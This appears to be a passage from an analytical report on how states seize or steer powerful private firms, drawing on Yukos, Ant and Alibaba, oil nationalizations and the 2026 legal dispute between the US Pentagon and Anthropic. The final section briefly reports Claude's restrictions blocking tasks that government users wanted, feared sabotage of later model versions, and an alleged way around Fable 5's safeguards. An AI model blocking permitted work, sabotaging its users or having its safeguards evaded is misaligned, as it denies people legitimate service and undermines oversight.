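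Enforcement has remained slow. England's Court of Appeal ordered Russia to put up nearly £1 million as security while it fights enforcement there, because the court saw a "real risk" that Russia would not pay if it lost (Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*). In Finland, a former Yukos subsidiary is pursuing €4.3 billion under another award, and other companies also have claims against Russia and Gazprom. There isn't enough Russian property in Finland to cover all the claims, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Yle сообщила о попытках взыскать с РФ и «Газпрома» в Финляндии* (2026).

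A treaty that protects foreign investors could make seizing an AI company more expensive for a government that owns a lot of property abroad or wants new foreign investment. But the Yukos shareholders waited more than 20 years and still have almost nothing, so a treaty would probably not deter a ruler who cares mainly about control.

### Ant and Alibaba

The Chinese government restrained its best-known tycoon without taking his companies. In a speech in Shanghai in October 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticized financial regulators and accused Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops. Ma controlled Ant Group, which ran the payment app Alipay and was about to sell shares worth more than $34 billion in what would have been the largest stock market listing to date. Ten days after the speech, and two days before trading was due to begin, the authorities halted the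 listing.

Regulators had a legitimate concern. Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but kept only about 2 percent of them on its own books, so banks would bear most of the losses if borrowers stopped paying. But the regulators knew this when they approved the listing, so the speech probably affected at least the timing.

In April 2021 China's competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or $2.8 billion, for forcing merchants to sell only on its platform. The fine was 4 percent of Alibaba's 2019 domestic sales and about 12 percent of its latest annual profit. The law allowed a fine of up to 10 percent of sales. Alibaba did not appeal, and it thanked the regulators in an open letter.

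Ma later gave up control of Ant in a reorganization, announced in January 2023, that cut his share of the votes from more than 50 percent to about 6 percent. He remained a very rich shareholder. Almost the reverse happened to Rockefeller, who kept his shares in all the successor companies. A government worried about private power can gain more by changing who holds a company's votes than by imposing a large fine.

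The campaign cost investors far more than the fines. Alibaba's New York shares fell 13 percent when regulators announced their investigation of the company on December 24, 2020. The loss, roughly $90 billion, was more than 30 times the eventual fine. The shares rose when the regulator announced the amount of the fine, which suggests that investors had feared something much worse. By October 2022, Alibaba's shares had fallen about 80 percent from their peak two years earlier. Ant valued itself at about $79 billion in a 2023 share buyback, a quarter of its expected value in 2020.

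The one-day fall is better evidence of the campaign's effect than the two-year decline, because pandemic lockdowns, a property slump and rising American interest rates also hurt Chinese companies. The effect on investment is harder to judge. Venture capital investment in China reached a record in 2021, as money moved from consumer internet companies to chips and other industries the government favored, then fell sharply in 2022. The campaign may therefore have redirected investment before reducing it.

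### One percent and a seat on the board

The Chinese state also bought small stakes with special rights, often called "golden shares". In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats. ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. State investors later took similar stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba.

An owner with 1 percent of the ordinary shares can easily be outvoted, but the agreement attached to a golden share can let the state appoint a director or veto certain decisions, such as what a platform publishes. This is a form of soft nationalization in which the state pays little and receives little of the profit, and the founders still have a reason to make the business grow.

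These stakes are usually in the Chinese subsidiary rather than the parent company. That is enough for officials to control what Chinese users see, but it gives them less influence over business abroad.

### The turn back toward private firms

By 2023 China's economy was weak and officials wanted private companies to invest again. Regulators fined Ant about $1 billion that July, which investors took as the end of the campaign. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs, including Ma and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek. China passed a law to promote the private economy later that year.

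This change fits the bargaining models. But no court can enforce the new law against the Communist Party's leaders, so investors have to judge how long the government will need them.

### State steering of AI labs

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes China's approach to its AI companies as "state steering". The government has so many ways to influence a private lab that it rarely needs to own one. The main ones are:

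- **Registration.** Companies must register models before offering them to the public, so officials can delay or block a product.
- **Computing power.** State-owned companies are building large computing centers, and officials can influence who gets to use them.
- **Procurement.** Government bodies and state-owned companies are important customers and can favor labs that support national plans.
- **Guidance.** Officials tell companies informally what they want, and a company that ignores them risks trouble with its registration, computing power or contracts.

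A state takeover could harm the labs, which depend on talented engineers, competition and freedom to experiment. A nationalized lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even if it got more computing power. The Cairo Review describes a more gradual danger in China, in which officials add so many controls that the labs become slow and cautious.

It lists five situations that could lead to harsher measures: an indispensable lab resisting guidance, a serious safety or political incident, a war or acute crisis, an American breakthrough while China still depends on private firms that do not share the state's aims, or labs moving their computing beyond the state's reach. Even then, it predicts that officials would start with tighter licensing, compulsory government access to models and partnerships with state-owned companies. This forecast is plausible, but outsiders cannot know how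 the Chinese leadership would respond.

### Travel bans and other controls in 2026

China tightened its controls on AI companies during 2026. In July officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models and had discussed them with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The labs would lose foreign customers under such limits.

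Since early 2026, the Chinese government has also required leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get permission before travelling abroad. In September, Bloomberg reported that this now applied to the spouses and children of some executives, even for short trips, as InternetUA relayed in *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, but its report is consistent with the exit bans the government publicly introduced that month for people it considers a threat to the country's industrial or technological security (AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

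China used to restrict travel abroad mainly for university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state-owned companies (정, 2026, *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*). It now treats some engineers at privately owned companies as it treats people who work on nuclear technology.

Chinese officials made Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company. Partly because of the deal, they then moved to restrict American investment in sensitive technology companies. China's internet regulator was also checking whether the AI labs DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Anthropic's Claude.

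One of the main protections AI owners have against seizure is that their engineers might emigrate, and travel bans weaken it. But a government cannot force engineers to have good ideas, and ambitious young researchers may move abroad before they become important enough to need permission to leave.

### Who gained

| Case | What happened to the owners | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| Loans for shares | They got valuable companies cheaply | Yeltsin, the tycoons and Soviet-era managers |
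| Yukos | They lost the company without compensation | Putin, Rosneft and, to a lesser extent, Gazprom |
| Ant and Alibaba | They kept most of their shares but lost much of their independence | The party leadership and some merchants |
| Chinese AI labs | They still own the labs, within limits set by officials | The state, and owners who cooperate |

The arbitrators in the Yukos case distinguished Rosneft's interests from the Russian public's, and doubted that destroying Yukos, the country's leading oil company, helped the public. Ordinary Russians did gain from a related increase in oil taxes. Yukos had lobbied hard against higher oil taxes, and Vladimir Dubov, one of its main shareholders, had chaired a tax subcommittee in parliament. In 2004 Russia raised the taxes to almost 90 cents of each dollar of the oil price above $25 a barrel, and put some of the money into a national reserve fund.

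That tax was a much better way to capture economic rent than the seizure of Yukos, because it applied to every oil company and left them in business. But Khodorkovsky's arrest probably made the tax easier to pass by frightening the industry's lobbyists. The arrest also helped Putin escape criticism, so the added revenue came with less political freedom for the public.

Chinese merchants gained more directly when the state made Alibaba stop demanding exclusive deals. Limits on Ant's lending may also have protected banks and borrowers. Citizens gained where their interests happened to match the leadership's, but they had no vote on the policy and could not stop officials from using the same powers to censor a platform.

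### Were these states too strong to be useful examples?

China's rulers controlled the army, police, courts and press long before Jack Ma became rich. His companies grew up inside that system and needed its licenses, so his defeat is unsurprising. The rulers' success against him is weak evidence of whether a democracy could restrain owners who can sue the government, fund its opponents and own newspapers.

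This objection is weaker for Russia. In the 1990s the government struggled to collect taxes and had to borrow from the tycoons, who helped keep its president in office. Yet eight years after the loans-for-shares auctions began, the government arrested the richest tycoon. Rising oil prices had helped it recover, and it had kept its police, prosecutors and security services throughout. A government that looks captured by private owners can therefore regain power over them quickly.

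Russian tycoons, however, did not supply the systems that the police and army needed to function. If AI owners did, the state might have no independent force left with which to regain power over them. The Russian example is therefore less reassuring about such owners than about owners who have only money and television stations.

The speed of these cases is attractive and dangerous for democracies. China halted the Ant listing in ten days because nobody could challenge the decision, and for the same reason Yukos's owners could not stop a rigged auction. But a democracy can act quickly and keep its courts if it passes the necessary law in advance, as the US Congress did for the railways in 1916.

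## Statistics and experiments on seizure and state ties

Several researchers have counted seizures of firms in dozens of countries. These counts are a better guide to how often seizures happen than famous cases such as Yukos. Others have studied private firms in China that take state money or sell to the police.

### Nearly 600 seizures

The management scholar Stephen Kobrin compiled the standard record of developing countries' seizures of foreign firms between 1960 and 1979. He counted "acts" instead of companies. An act is the forced sale or seizure of any number of firms in the same country, industry and year. Sri Lanka's takeover of 233 tea estates could therefore count the same as Peru's seizure of one huge oil company, as Kennedy (1992) explains in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*.

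Extended to 1985, the record contains 598 acts of seizure in 79 countries. Seizures increased from the mid-1960s, peaked in 1974 and 1975, and became rare in the 1980s. In a longer list of 703 acts between 1922 and 2006, more than half took place from 1970 to 1976. About 41 percent of the acts on that list were in oil, mining and farming, 24 percent in manufacturing, and 10 percent in banking and insurance.

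Just 28 of the more than 300 governments that held power in these countries from 1960 to 1985 carried out 374 of the 598 acts of seizure. All 28 had taken foreign firms in every major part of the economy, and Kennedy studied the history of each. Nineteen came to power by force or through a violent struggle for independence. Most ruled former colonies, and foreigners usually owned the banks, mines or oil fields.

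Chile is the most useful comparison because its president, Salvador Allende, won power in an election. Leaders in Argentina, Bolivia and Brazil had also favored state ownership, but only Allende seized foreign firms on a massive scale. Foreign companies dominated Chile's copper industry, while the other three countries had either nationalized such industries already or never let foreigners dominate them. Kennedy concludes that mass seizures were a political reaction against dependence on foreigners. If he is right, a country whose hospitals and banks all relied on one foreign AI company might seize the company's local operations even at a large economic loss. But many governments that inherited foreign-owned mines and banks did not seize everything, so dependence cannot be the whole explanation.

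Political violence explains less about seizures than researchers once thought. A 1980 analysis of 50 countries by David Jodice linked internal war to seizures. Minor repeated the analysis in *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity*, using the published versions of Jodice's data, and found that internal war accounted for at most 6.5 percent of the differences in seizures between countries. Thirty-five of the 50 countries had less internal war during the years of seizures than in the decade before. Unstable export earnings were a better predictor of seizures.

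### Why the seizures stopped

Kobrin gave four reasons for the decline:

- By 1976 governments had already taken nearly all the foreign mines and oil companies.
- Memories of colonial rule were fading.
- Officials had become much better at regulating foreign firms.
- Governments needed foreign money to pay for oil and service their debts.

Kobrin thought better regulation mattered most. A government that can inspect a company's accounts and set its taxes can get much of what it wants without owning the company. Rich countries have experienced regulators and tax offices, which is a reason to expect them to restrain AI owners through taxes and rules. That reason is weaker if the regulators cannot understand the models.

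Kennedy doubted that the need for foreign money would protect investors for long, because voters might come to resent the lenders and foreign owners. In 1992 he warned that Argentina was taking a serious risk by selling its state oil company, YPF. Argentina took YPF back from its Spanish owner, Repsol, in 2012. Seizures worldwide had become more common again from the mid-1990s, though they stayed well below their 1970s level.

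Counts of seizures leave out the companies that paid more tax, or never invested, because they feared seizure. Investors seem to respond to this risk. A fall in expropriation risk of one standard deviation (roughly the typical gap between a country and the average) is associated with a 72 percent increase in foreign investment.

These records cover foreign owners in poorer countries, which is the larger problem with using them to predict what will happen to AI owners. The US government would be dealing mostly with American owners, who vote, donate to campaigns and can sue in their own courts. The records are a better guide to what might happen to data centers that American companies are building abroad, such as OpenAI's Stargate project in the United Arab Emirates.

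### Oil prices and weak institutions

Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, studied oil nationalizations around the world from 1960 to 2006. An earlier version of their data, ending in 2002, contained 73 nationalizations. Governments were more likely to nationalize when the oil price was high compared with its long-run trend and when parliaments, courts or other bodies placed few limits on the leader.

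High oil prices lead to seizures even though a government could instead raise taxes and let the more efficient private company keep pumping. Suppose a company normally earns 100 a year and pays 60 in tax, while the state could earn only 50 a year by running the field itself. Then the oil price jumps, and profit is 300 this year before returning to normal. With a discount factor of 0.9, taxing the company at the usual 60 percent is worth 180 this year plus 540 for all later years, or 720. Seizure is worth 300 this year plus 450 for all later years, or 750, so the government seizes the field.

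A 75 percent tax for that one year would have been better for both sides. The government would have received 765 in total, and the company would have kept its business. But *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Sonin and Kolotilin, 2007), an early version of the same research, assumes that the company cannot commit to paying the high tax and the government cannot commit to leaving the company alone. BP's chief executive once said that governments renegotiate every contract they have with oil companies.

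Seizure is worthwhile in this example because the boom is temporary, whereas in the bargaining models expected growth protects owners. The oil results are therefore most worrying for an AI company that has just had an exceptional year and is not expected to have a better one.

Guriev and colleagues also compared each country with itself in other years, a method called country fixed effects. This removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as culture or geology. The results held up, so a given country was more likely to nationalize when its institutions had weakened.

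This evidence still doesn't prove that prices or institutions caused the seizures. All countries face roughly the same world oil price in a given year, so the study has only 47 years of price changes, however many countries it includes. Prices were high in the 1970s, but that decade also followed the end of many colonial empires, which may have contributed to the seizures. Seizures may also have raised prices, because governments that had taken over their oil could cut output. The effect of institutions is also hard to isolate, since a coup can both remove the limits on a leader and bring to power someone who already wanted to nationalize.

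Oil prices fell in the 1980s just when few foreign oil companies were left to seize, which makes it hard to tell why nationalizations stopped. Seizures rose again when prices climbed in the 2000s, as Guriev and colleagues describe in a VoxEU article. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips had to abandon their projects in Venezuela in 2007, and Bolivia and Ecuador forced concessions from foreign companies. Shell sold control of a Russian project to Gazprom after an environmental agency threatened its license. This second wave, in a different political era, makes it more likely that prices themselves matter.

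### What rulers gain from oil

Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, studied 65 oil-producing countries from 1945 to 2005. He counted a nationalization when a country set up a national oil company, which gives only 45 cases since the 1930s. He, too, found that high prices and weak limits on leaders made nationalization more likely. Countries also tended to nationalize after others had done so. Mahdavi attributes this to the risk of retaliation, which is greatest for the first government to act and falls as others follow, because it becomes harder to punish them all. If one country seized a foreign AI company's data centers and escaped punishment, others might quickly do the same.

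A sense of unfairness may also have contributed to nationalization. Between 1930 and 1950, Britain consistently received more of the profit from Iran's oil than Iran did, while Saudi Arabia and the United States split the profits from Saudi oil almost equally. Iran nationalized in 1951, when oil prices were low, and Saudi Arabia waited until 1974. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the others, because two countries are too few to prove it and Mahdavi's statistical test uses membership of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, as a rough stand-in for resentment.

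Rulers have a clear financial motive to nationalize oil, because a state company can send all its profits to the treasury instead of sharing them with foreigners. It also provides well-paid jobs for political allies. Rulers must weigh these gains against lost efficiency and the risk of an embargo like those that followed Mexico's nationalization in 1938 and Iran's in 1951. In a later book, *Power Grab* (2020), Mahdavi argues that rulers who nationalized oil did collect more revenue and that the money helped them stay in power. However, rulers who were already secure may have been more willing to nationalize, which would make nationalization look more helpful than it was.

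National oil companies now control between 73 and 95 percent of the world's oil reserves, depending on how fields shared with private firms are counted. These states clearly overcame private owners, but it is much less clear that citizens benefited. In 78 countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expropriation between 1960 and 2006 was associated with more repression. Insecure leaders may use both to hold on to power, in which case seizing firms does not itself make a government more repressive. Even so, citizens have little reason to assume that a ruler who seizes a large company does it for their benefit.

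### From oil wells to data centers

Oil is the natural industry in which to test the obsolescing bargain, the decline in a company's bargaining power after it invests. FREE Policy Briefs' *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* (2022) describes a test using the oil majors, which have operated for decades in many countries at once. In countries with few limits on the leader's power, the companies invested, produced and paid taxes later than elsewhere, as Thomas and Worrall's model predicts.

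The oil record therefore supports the obsolescing bargain, but companies that see the danger can slow it down, and the timing of seizures depends on prices and other countries' behavior as well as the age of the investment.

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares "sovereign AI" with the oil concessions of the twentieth-century Middle East. Companies such as the chipmaker Nvidia use the label when they sell countries AI infrastructure of their own. Oil companies also presented themselves as partners in building a nation. In Iran, a British company used complicated royalty formulas to settle disputes without giving up control of the oil. By the 1970s, new contracts gave producing countries more formal authority, but many could not examine the companies' operations closely enough to use it.

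Some countries still depended on foreigners after nationalizing their oil because local workers had learned to operate particular companies' machines, while the research and engineering took place abroad. Yew and colleagues see a similar risk in AI. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers in India, and commercial use of one of its main software tools requires a license priced per Nvidia chip. Developers who know only one company's tools will still need that company even if their government owns the building.

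Governments can escape this kind of dependence, but it takes time. In 1962, the year Algeria became independent, its oil industry had 9 Algerian managers and engineers and 562 foreign ones. By 1971 it had 970 Algerian ones and 381 foreign ones. That was fast enough for oil, which changed little in those nine years, but a nine-year-old AI system is almost worthless.

Yew and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison has limits. Oil companies came for something the country already had, whereas AI companies bring the valuable thing with them. Data centers also differ from oil fields in several other ways that affect what a government would get by seizing them.

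| | Oil field | Data center |
|---|---|---|
| Can the owner move it? | No | The building stays, but the owner can ship out chips and copy models abroad |
| Where does the value come from? | The host country's ground | Mostly imported chips and models |
| How long does it last without new investment? | Often decades | A few years, until better chips and models appear |
| Can the owner disable it from abroad? | Rarely | Often, by withdrawing models, software or updates |
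| What does it need from the host? | Land, labor and a route to market | Land, a great deal of electricity and network connections |

A provider's ability to disable its service matters most in a dispute. In 2025, Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit's access to some of its cloud services. A government that seized a foreign data center would still have the chips and could run models that anyone can download, but it might lose access to the best models within minutes.

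A host government has the most bargaining power over a company soon after the company installs expensive new chips. As the chips age, the government needs the company to replace them, so the two may have to bargain again with every upgrade.

### Do private firms want the state as an investor?

If private owners wanted close ties to the state, firms and the state could fuse without pressure from officials. Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2024) tested whether owners want such ties in *Investing with the Government*, a field experiment in China's venture capital and private equity industry. Fund managers there raise money from investors and put it into young companies. Government bodies are among the largest investors, so a manager can often choose between public and private money.

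The experimenters worked with a leading provider of data and other services to the industry. They surveyed managers and investors, who together handled nearly $1 trillion. Each participant rated profiles of imaginary partners whose characteristics, including government ties, varied at random. Participants knew the profiles were invented, but they had a reason to answer honestly because their ratings would help match them with real partners.

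The average private fund manager disliked investors with government ties. Because the ties were assigned at random, differences between investors such as size or experience cannot explain this. The best-performing private managers felt the dislike most strongly, while managers of state-owned funds did not share it. The main reason seems to have been political interference in the private managers' decisions.

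These managers apparently valued their freedom more than the favors a government investor could do for them. If AI owners feel the same way, the strongest companies will try to keep the state out while weaker ones accept its money, so a government that buys stakes only in willing companies could end up with the worst ones. However, the experiment measured what firms want, and a Chinese company that officials ask to sell a golden share may not feel free to refuse. The fund managers also had other sources of money, which an AI company might not have if it needed tens of billions of dollars for chips.

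### Police as customers

Firms that dislike the state as a shareholder may still find it a very good customer. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) combined records of Chinese government purchases with data on local unrest and on the companies that made facial-recognition software. Local governments bought more of this software after protests and other unrest.

The economists used the weather to test whether the software reduced unrest. Weather affects how likely people are to protest, but it does not depend on how worried the police are. Weather that usually encouraged protest led to less of it in places that had bought more facial recognition. This is much better evidence than a simple comparison of cities, since the police buy the most software where they expect the most trouble. But the data on unrest came from news reports, so part of the effect could be better censorship.

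The suppliers also gained. They produced about 49 percent more software in the two years after winning a contract, including products for private customers, and became more likely to export. Companies without contracts did not noticeably suffer. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found that suppliers later made more commercial software if the police who hired them had more surveillance cameras. Access to government data is therefore a likely reason for the gains. A company can train its software on police video and use what it learns in products for shops and banks.

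In this case, rulers and technology owners both gained at the expense of people who wanted to protest. But the state could still restrain owners, as it did with Ant and Alibaba, so the two groups had not fused. The state could reward some owners while curbing others, perhaps because it had many suppliers to choose from.

Both the experiment and the work on facial recognition come from China, where companies have little hope of winning a lawsuit against the police and voters cannot remove the officials who sign the contracts. They are strong evidence of cause and effect there, but courts and elections might change the results in America or Europe. Governments elsewhere want the same products. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same four economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese facial recognition in years when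 they had domestic unrest.

Facial recognition is also much narrower than the AI models that companies sell now. Its makers needed pictures of faces, which the police had in huge numbers. Makers of language models can get most of their training text without the police, so government data may be less valuable to AI companies today. But their models can do far more for a government, including reading messages and writing reports on the people who sent them.

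## The United States government's disputes with AI firms in 2026

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its AI models for two purposes, and the government responded by trying to cut the company off from federal agencies and defense contractors. Anthropic did not give in. Judges have blocked much of the government's response but have so far let the Pentagon stop using Claude.

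### Two limits on military use

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of the dispute. It draws on emails and government documents that came out in the lawsuit. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

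Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. The prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

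In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar language into every Pentagon AI contract in January 2026. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth called the concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the military.

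### A threat to compel and a threat to exclude

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with the Pentagon or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because the label implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security while using the act implied that it was essential.

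The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act on AI companies in 2023, but only to make them share information such as safety-test results and details of their large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review. Hegseth's threat to override the terms on which a company sells its product was much more intrusive. He chose the label instead, so the judges did not have to decide whether the act goes that far. Even if it does, the Pentagon would still have relied for future models on engineers whose company thought these uses unsafe.

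Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies that relied on it up to six months. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time. Hegseth then announced that no business working with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic, even unrelated ones. Several agencies cut off Claude within hours. On March 3, Hegseth formally applied the label under two separate laws.

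### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under one of the laws can go only to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Judge Lin, in a trial court | Three appeals judges |
| Law behind the label | A 2010 law on the military's sensitive computer systems | A 2018 law on government supply chains |
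| Other measures in the case | Trump's ban on federal use and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic | None |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by two votes to one, September 25 |

Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26, less than a month after Trump announced the ban. In August she ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. She also found that officials should have given the company a chance to respond first, and that Anthropic did not fall under the 2010 law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system.

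Much of Lin's evidence came from the government's own files. The government's whole case for the label was a four-page memo, written one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Its author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, wrote that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

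The government's explanation of the danger also changed. Michael first said that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. After Anthropic gave evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, the government argued instead that the company might sabotage a later version.

Government lawyers said that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly, and would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. Lin was not persuaded, because the restrictions had been in place for two years before anyone called them a security risk. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that her final order made the block on the measures permanent.

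The appeals judges in Washington were more deferential from the start, refusing in April to suspend the label while the case proceeded. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

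In September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that they held the 2018 law does not require bad intent, so they judged Anthropic's actions rather than its motives. A company could therefore "manipulate" a system, in the law's sense, by openly limiting what the system does. The majority noted that restrictions in Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users wanted. In one such case, described in Lin's order, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

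On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company favored regulating AI (Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In their April order, the judges had already called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the label (reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*).

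Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against "nefarious actors" who use deception, and that under the majority's reading any contractor becomes a risk if it can enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, agrees with her. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) agrees with her on the history of the law and criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary.

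The majority's concern was reasonable, since a military customer cannot easily predict how the next version of a model will behave, and Anthropic had said openly that it objected to some lawful uses. But unpredictability alone cannot justify singling out Anthropic, because the same reasoning would let the Pentagon label any AI supplier a supply risk. At a hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), but in San Francisco the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models.

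The two rulings disagree about the government's motive, but both can be in force at once because they concern different laws and different orders. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Defense Department work. The Pentagon may not stop those contractors from using Claude elsewhere, and the president's ban on use by the rest of the government remains blocked. Neither court can overrule the other. The government's appeal against Lin's March order went to a different appeals court, which put the appeal on hold until the Washington judges ruled.

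Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). Three cases are not much to base a forecast on, and appeals courts rarely grant full-court rehearings.

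### What the label cost

Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The evidence before Lin included the company's forecast that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026. Before Lin blocked the measures, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about them, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

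Some companies may give up Claude even where the law lets them keep it. After the September ruling, attorneys at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). A contractor that uses Claude throughout its business may struggle to prove that none of that work went into a military product. Hegseth's wider ban could therefore keep some of its effect even though Lin struck it down.

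The damage was nevertheless small compared with Anthropic's growth. The whole $200 million agreement was worth slightly more than one day of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In November, less than two months after the appeals court upheld the label, investors valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion. Government lawyers had already cited its rising valuation as evidence that it was not being harmed. Lin answered that her March order had prevented most of the harm, so the valuation doesn't show what the full set of measures would have done.

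A smaller company, or one that sold mainly to the military, might have had to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic could refuse because most of its customers were outside the military, so Hegseth's attempt to target those customers was the most dangerous part of the government's response.

### Punishing a supplier and asking it for more

The war with Iran began the day after Trump's ban. The Maven system, which the military used to choose targets, reportedly ran on Claude at the time (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). This shows that the military was using Claude for important work, but not that it had no alternative. The phase-out is better evidence of dependence. Trump gave agencies six months and threatened Anthropic with prosecution if it didn't cooperate, which would make little sense if the agencies could have switched models in a week.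 The Pentagon was still removing Claude in late September, after its own 180-day deadline.

Officials also wanted Anthropic's newer models. On April 7, five weeks after Hegseth applied the label, the company announced it would offer its Mythos model to selected organizations to help them defend their computer networks. It briefed senior officials before anyone outside the company received the model and later gave government partners access. Amodei met White House officials on April 17. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun using Mythos around then, and The Cairo Review cites reports that the NSA used it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was apparently adopting an Anthropic model while another part of the department was trying to remove one.

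Anthropic could not switch off the copies of Claude already on Pentagon systems, but each new version is a separate model that only Anthropic can train and deliver. The government could do without the previous year's Claude more easily than without Mythos, which gave Anthropic some bargaining power even while it was losing in court.

The Pentagon had bargaining power too, because it had other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. If OpenAI and the others had insisted on the same two limits, Hegseth would have had to accept them, use the Defense Production Act or do without the best models.

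### Fable 5, the June order and the White House Accord

In June 2026 the government also ordered a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model that the company considered ready for the public. Officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards but published no evidence. Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing provider, had reportedly alerted them. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify a broad restriction.

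This account comes from the Cairo Review, which could not establish which officials had the authority to restrict a model. It suggests that the White House, intelligence agencies and companies improvised the decision. Some of the details are classified or disputed. If the account is right, the government delayed a product without clear rules or a public explanation, and the company went along with it. The officials may have been right about the danger.

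An executive order issued that month sets up a 30-day review rather than a licensing system for advanced models. Companies give the government access to a new model before release so that officials can test it in secret. The review is voluntary, but several AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects early access and regular consultation from them. After Fable 5, a company that skipped the review would not know whether officials would restrict its model anyway.

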